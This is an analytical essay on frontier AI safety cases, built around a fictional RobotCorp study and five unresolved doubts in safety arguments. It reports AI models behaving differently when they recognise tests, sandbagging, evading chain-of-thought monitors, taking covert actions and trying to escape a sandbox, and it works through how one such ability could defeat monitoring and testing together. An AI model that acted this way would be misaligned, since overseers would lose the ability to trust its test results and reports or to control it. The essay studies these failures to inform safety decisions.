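A company that builds products with another developer's AI model might hope to reuse that developer's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories, and which wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. Four people played the roles of safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks.

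The reviewers found three obstacles to applying DeepMind's safety argument to RobotCorp. First, DeepMind had argued only about use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. RobotCorp would be buying the model without that oversight, so the argument no longer supported the claim. DeepMind's inability argument had in effect been a control argument, as the reviewers had suspected on first reading. Second, RobotCorp's threshold for harm was $10 million or a single death, much lower than the $1 billion the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. Third, the defeaters in DeepMind's case were still unresolved.

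The team therefore built a larger safety case and kept DeepMind's argument as one of three supports. The second is physical limits that constrain the robots even if the software is faulty. The third is automatic and human checks on every change before it enters the product.

The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months of using the agent is below 1 in 10,000. The team divided this allowance among human malice, the agent's mistakes and scheming:

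$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's other systems. The team hadn't yet decided how to divide the last 1 in 40,000 between these, but its claim about the robots' software already uses all of it, leaving nothing for the other systems. The team's own list of defeaters includes the broader objection that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure.

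That list has 18 defeaters. One is out of date because the team replaced the claim it attacked, and the other 17 are open or unresolved. Eleven of the 18 concern the argument inherited from DeepMind, including that the tests are narrow, that the human results are noisy and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues plan to remove that argument from future versions, which would make those doubts irrelevant to the case without answering them.

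A separate table covers ten doubts about oversight, several of which came from the DeepMind review:

| What the team did | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the assumption that the doubt attacked | 4 | The agent may write better code than any reviewer |
| Answered separately | 3 | Harmful code may already be in products that customers have bought |
| Answered in part | 1 | Code may meet its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong |
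| Left to the physical limits | 1 | Faulty code that gets through may cause physical harm |
| Deliberately left unanswered | 1 | Sandbagging may make the agent look less capable than it is |

The team responded to the four doubts in the first row by repairing the argument rather than refuting them. DeepMind had assumed that human oversight would work about as well on AI as on people. The team withdrew this assumption because nobody had measured anything that could confirm or refute it. The new argument assumes an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, and requires the checks to catch a set share of the harmful changes that testers plant. This claim is better because a test could prove it wrong, but the team had not yet run one, and the safety case marks the evidence for these checks "to be gathered".

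The two tables can also give different impressions of the same doubt, so someone who read only one could easily misjudge how much the team had settled. The possibility that the agent's coding ability lets it get past reviewers is "cancelled" in the table on oversight, because the new checks don't depend on outwitting the agent. In the main list, a similar doubt is still unresolved because DeepMind's argument remains in the case.

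The decision to leave sandbagging unanswered is harder to defend, because RobotCorp relies on earlier tests of the agent's abilities to decide how skilled an opponent to design its checks for. If the agent hid its ability in those tests, "at least as good as our best reviewer" may be too low a standard, and the checks could pass every trial and still miss what the agent can really do. The team reasons that the checks don't depend on the earlier tests because they examine the code the agent writes, but that is true only once the checks are running.

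By the end, the team no longer thought it could justify using the agent with the evidence available. It therefore changed the decision, so that RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to keep paying for the controls and tests that might justify using the agent later.

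## Doubts that frontier AI safety arguments cannot yet close

A real developer would run into most of the doubts that stopped the team at the fictional RobotCorp. Five doubts weaken nearly every safety argument for a frontier model, though developers can partly answer each one. The model may recognise tests or underperform on them, and better elicitation might reveal abilities that the testers missed. Test tasks may not represent real use, the model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour, and the list of threats may be incomplete.

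### The model may recognise tests or underperform on them

Most published safety arguments depend on the claim that a model behaves in use as it did in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undercuts that claim. Even accurate test results can be a poor guide to the model's behavior outside the tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This would strongly support a trustworthiness argument if the models had become more honest, but Apollo Research warns that the models' awareness of their situation could explain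 part of the fall. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that the models schemed less because they recognised they were being tested.

Later models recognise tests more often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's 2025 model showed awareness of being in a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in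 Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested makes models look safer, so a developer may not be able to allow for it with a safety margin. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models control robots in simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be correct, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the liquid.

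OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a similar surprise. Some models often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what a model believes the test is measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) supports this by linking one kind of awareness, the belief that a test measures capabilities, to compliance with requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness.

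The problem also grows as awareness becomes more common. Suppose suspicion does lower a model's unsafe rate from 39% to 24%. If the model suspects a test in one episode out of five, testers measure an overall rate of 36%, close to the true 39%. If it suspects a test in nine episodes out of ten, they measure 25.5%, and only one episode in ten can reveal the higher rate.

Sandbagging is the main worry for an inability argument. In its 2026 Risk Report, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic also thinks that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

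The best available answer to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This probably helps for a while, but OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. A developer could also suppress signs of evaluation awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* argues that lowering the overall rate of awareness is not a reliable goal when different kinds have different effects.

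To close the doubt, a developer would have to show that the model can't tell tests from real use. The developer could mix the two and ask the model to sort them. Accuracy near 50% would be reassuring, but a model with a reason to hide its awareness could answer badly on purpose. The developer would therefore also need a reliable way to detect that awareness from the model's internal activity. Developers can partly check for sandbagging by training a copy of the model to hide a known ability and seeing whether testers who don't know about it can recover it. But this measures how well testers find hiding that the model was taught, and a model that learned to hide on its own might do it differently.

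### Elicitation may miss what better tools or more effort would bring out

Even a model that isn't deliberately underperforming can score below its actual capability if testers give it too little time or the wrong tools. Inability arguments depend on the claim that testing fully elicited the model's capabilities, and this possibility casts doubt on that claim.

A low score on a capability test doesn't show why the model scored low. According to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on tests for the company's High level of biological capability, and made small progress on tests for the more dangerous Critical level. The drop on the High tests could reflect slightly lower capability, chance, weaker elicitation or sandbagging, and thezvi worries about sandbagging.

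The tested system may also differ from the one people use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in the case's top claim meant only the language model or also the software around it, including long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Unless the claim specifies this, nobody can tell whether testing fully elicited the system's capabilities.

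OpenAI now searches harder for misbehaviour in its models by having AI agents act as auditors that try to provoke it. These agents can make far more attempts than human testers could. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's approach, points out that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources. If an auditor finds nothing, the developer has learned only that this auditor found no misbehaviour with the access and resources it had.

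A developer can at least measure what more effort brings. Suppose testers keep doubling their effort, and the model's score on a set of hacking exercises rises from 12% to 18%, then 21%, then 22.5%. Each gain is half the previous one. If the pattern continues, the score levels off at

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24\%$$

The curve only shows how the model's score would change with more of the same kind of effort. If an apprentice would score 40%, the model seems to be comfortably below that level, but someone may release a tool next month that lets it keep notes over several days, and its score would then start rising along a new curve.

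To allow for this, the developer could give last year's models this year's tools and see how much their scores improve. If the largest past improvement was a factor of 1.5, the estimated ceiling rises from 24% to 36%, still below the apprentice's score. If it was a factor of 2, the ceiling rises to 48% and the inability argument fails. This test gives a reason for choosing a particular safety margin, which the cyber template lacks.

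More work could therefore close much of this doubt for a limited period, provided the model isn't sandbagging and the developer can withdraw it when elicitation improves. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it and other people can keep improving the tools around it for years, so the inability claim has to cover tools that don't exist yet.

### Proxy tasks may not represent real use

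Testers use simpler proxy tasks in place of dangerous real ones. A model's performance on these proxy tasks supports a safety claim only if it predicts what the model does in real work.

The prediction sometimes fails even for a well-known threat. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI on a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, monitors caught unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. As thezvi explains it, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and when the model reached the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in, it tried to get out. OpenAI responded sensibly: it paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Sandbox escape was already a known threat, so the gap was in the tests, not in the list of threats.

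An Anthropic paper published in November 2026 argues that single prompts and refusal rates may also fail to reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that each step from a single model to a system of several agents brings more sources of variation.

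OpenAI has some evidence on the other side. When it compared tests with real use, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models. A safety case usually needs more than a ranking, because it claims that a risk is below some level. If three models ignore a warning in 4%, 2% and 1% of tests, the test ranks them correctly whether their rates in real use are 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1% or 12%, 6% and 3%.

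A developer could close this gap for common failures with only time and honest record-keeping. Before each release, it would use the test results to predict how often the model will ignore warnings in real use, publish the prediction, and later compare it with what happened. If the predictions were accurate for several releases in a row, outsiders would have good reason to trust the next one.

Comparing a predicted failure rate with the real one is harder for catastrophic failures because, hopefully, none will have happened. The comparison also includes only failures that somebody notices. Customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so a test that predicted last year's failures well may not cover the new uses.

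### Written reasoning may not show what drives behaviour

A control argument may include the claim that a model planning something harmful would reveal the plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it. But the model may act for reasons other than the ones it writes down, or write nothing relevant.

There is evidence for both. In the 2025 study of scheming, Apollo Research found rare cases in which models took covert actions without mentioning the rules they had learned, and a very few in which they invented rules or badly misrepresented them. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 suggested that its awareness of tests influenced its behaviour even when it didn't put that awareness into words. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

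Outsiders can often read little of a model's reasoning. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions about evaluation awareness. Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries of its reasoning, which contained no sign of awareness. Either the model had no such awareness, or the summaries omitted signs of it.

The best answer is to monitor the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Thezvi expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value, but accepts that monitors with access to both could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

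Testing a monitor on recorded incidents gives a useful estimate of the share of incidents it catches, but the estimate is probably too high. Recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so they are likely to be easier to detect than the rest. Wald's data on returning planes had the same problem, because it left out the planes that were shot down. Simulated incidents avoid this bias only to the extent that their designers can imagine what a more capable model would do.

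Records could settle part of the doubt by showing whether a developer penalised a model in training for revealing bad intentions. METR got a more accurate answer to this question from Anthropic by asking for details. Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the model's actions by changing or deleting a step. If the model can't do a task without writing out the steps, a monitor has a good chance of seeing the plan, but that chance falls as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

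The remaining doubt depends on whether anyone can read a model's aims from its internal activity and verify the reading, which is still a research problem. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". This is the right claim to test, and the assessors may well find that it holds only for some kinds of subversion.

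### The list of threats may be incomplete

A developer who claims that a model poses no unacceptable risk also claims to know what the risks are. If the developer's list of risks is missing a threat, the system can still cause harm even when every argument about the listed risks is sound.

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case found that DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment separately but doesn't cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is itself scheming. They also describe "precursor" pathways, in which one model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model needn't be malicious, because staff who rely on it too much could let those systems decay. A safety case that covers one model for a few months would miss this, since the harm happens after the case has expired. In their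 RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues add the possibility of attacks on the assurance infrastructure, which presumably includes the software and records that supply the evidence.

Even mature industries have trouble identifying every hazard. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that software met its requirements. They trace all software-related accidents to requirements that did not address some hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the possibility of a fault in a single sensor. Aircraft engineers at least know that their product will be used to fly passengers, whereas a frontier model may be used in a hospital, bank or factory without its developer ever knowing.

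The usual answer is to have several teams search independently, release the model to a few users first, and watch for surprises. OpenAI's monitored internal use worked this way. This approach works best when threats start small and leave time to react, so it helps least with a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to plan for recovery as well. They think resilience is much harder to achieve against events that the designers dismissed or never imagined than against events they planned for. Some harms, such as the release of secret information, allow no recovery.

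Nobody can close this doubt for a model that anyone may use for anything. It is more manageable for a narrow use, where engineers can, for example, list what a factory robot could hit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue on similar grounds in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that people should focus on the safe use of AI rather than on safe AI. This approach helps a company like RobotCorp, but the model's developer can still say little about uses that nobody has analysed.

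### What failure-free trials can show

Even if a developer answered all five doubts, so that the tests were realistic, the model performed as well as it could, and the list of threats was complete, there would still be a limit to what the tests could prove.

Black-box testing means giving a system inputs and observing its outputs without using any knowledge of how it works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't support claims of very low failure rates. The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose a model does something harmful in exactly one task out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To rule out this rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

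$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

That means 2,995 trials, or about 3,000. If the model causes harm in one of them, the developer needs about 4,740 trials with no further harm to make the same claim. For other rates, the number of trials is roughly three divided by the rate. The last column assumes that each trial takes an hour and the developer runs 100 copies of the model at once.

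| Rate to rule out | Trials without harm | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 3,400 years |

AI developers can test 100 copies of a model for the price of computing time, which aircraft makers can't do with a new plane. For short automated tests, demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10,000 looks affordable. But Bloomfield and Rushby consider even 1 in 1,000 demanding, and there are good reasons to agree. The trials have to be independent and typical of real use, and 3,000 variations on 20 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 20 trials. A study of how much a model helps human novices would need thousands of novices. A rate of 1 in 1,000 also isn't very safe, since it would be consistent with up to 1,000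 harmful acts a day if people gave the model a million such tasks daily.

Flight-control engineers use tests mainly to check their understanding of the software. Developers of frontier models don't understand their systems that well, so they have to rely on random testing, red-teaming and similar methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give "very low confidence".

Evaluation awareness makes the arithmetic worse, because it puts a ceiling on what any number of trials can show. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is safe, and believes that one unsafe model in ten would recognise every test and behave well in it. These deceptive models make up 5% of the starting possibilities. Enough clean trials will rule out all the other unsafe models, but will never rule out these. Confidence that the model is safe can therefore never rise above

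$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.05} \approx 91\%$$

Three million trials would leave the developer no better off than 30,000. Only another kind of evidence can raise the figure.

### Whether several imperfect lines of evidence are enough

Developers can reply that they don't rely on testing alone. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial auditing, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any one of them. Anthropic also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument, according to Business Standard.

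This is a good reply when the target is modest. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that earlier confidence in a system can greatly reduce the testing it needs. Suppose other evidence makes a developer 90% sure that a model never does a certain harmful thing. Suppose also that if the model does do it, it does so at least once in 1,000 tasks. About 750 clean trials then raise that confidence to 95%, a quarter of the number that testing alone required. The 90% has to come from something other than similar tests, or the developer has counted the same evidence twice.

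Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any realistic method could reach the confidence required for catastrophic harms, even with several different arguments for the same claim.

Whether the lines of evidence are really separate matters more than how many there are. Imagine a company that uses a model as a coding agent. Tests suggest that the agent attempts sabotage in at most 1 task out of 1,000, a monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, and containment fails to stop 1 in 20 of those that get past the monitor. If these are independent, successful sabotage happens in at most

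$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

of tasks. Now suppose that the agent recognises tests and also knows how to avoid the monitor. In real use it attempts sabotage in 1 task out of 50, and the monitor misses every attempt. The rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{50} \times 1 \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

which is 200 times higher. One ability of the model has defeated two of the three protections.

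Containment still works in this example because it doesn't depend on what the model knows or intends. The same is true of a limit on how hard a robot can push, or a rule that no single change to a company's software reaches more than 1% of its customers on the first day. Several imperfect lines of evidence may well be enough when at least one doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or intentions and people can repair the worst remaining harm.

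### What a decision-maker can do with each doubt

An executive or regulator who has to decide whether to approve a model can't wait until all five doubts are resolved. It helps to separate what the developer could settle with more work from what it may not yet be able to settle.

| Doubt | More work could settle | Current science may not settle | What a decision-maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising or underperforming on tests | Whether testers can find an ability that someone taught a model to hide | Whether a capable model is hiding its awareness or an ability | Assume that the model has the ability, and require controls that would still work |
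| Weak elicitation | Whether testers used the tools that users have, and how much new tools helped older models | What tools invented later will bring out | Set an expiry date, and require the power to withdraw the model |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Whether tests predict common failures | Whether they predict rare, catastrophic ones | Release to a few users first, and compare predictions with results |
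| Misleading reasoning | Whether training penalised honest reasoning, and how many known incidents monitors catch | Whether the reasoning shows the model's real aims | Give no credit for clean reasoning unless the actions are clean too |
| Missing threats | Which threats apply to a defined, narrow use | Which threats apply to unlimited use | Approve defined uses, and prepare for recovery |

For doubts in the second column, the decision-maker should usually insist on the work needed to resolve them, because accepting them as residual would only save the developer time. Apollo Research's assessment is a good example of such work. Two of its four claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Training data and logs provide direct evidence on both, although logs contain only what someone recorded. Six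 people will spend four months inside OpenAI on the assessment. thezvi thinks this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

Insisting on more work is less useful for the doubts in the third column. A developer that has run 3,000 tests can run 3,000 more, which will feel like progress, but a model that recognised the first set as tests will probably recognise the second. The decision-maker has to rely less on resolving the doubt, for example by assuming the worst about the model's abilities, as in the first row, or by approving a more limited use.

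Decision-makers also need to know which of these doubts they are relying on experts to understand for them. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a short statement arguing that they understand enough to decide. The statement would list what they don't understand and whether that matters, and other people could question it. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for checking such statements but have not yet tried them. Still, an executive who has to write "I don't know whether this model can recognise our tests" may think harder about approving the model than one who reads the same sentence in an appendix.

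If the harm from a failure would be severe and irreversible, and a single hidden ability in the model could defeat every protection, the available evidence can't justify approval, however many tests the model has passed. The decision-maker can wait for better methods or restrict the model to uses where a mistake is survivable.
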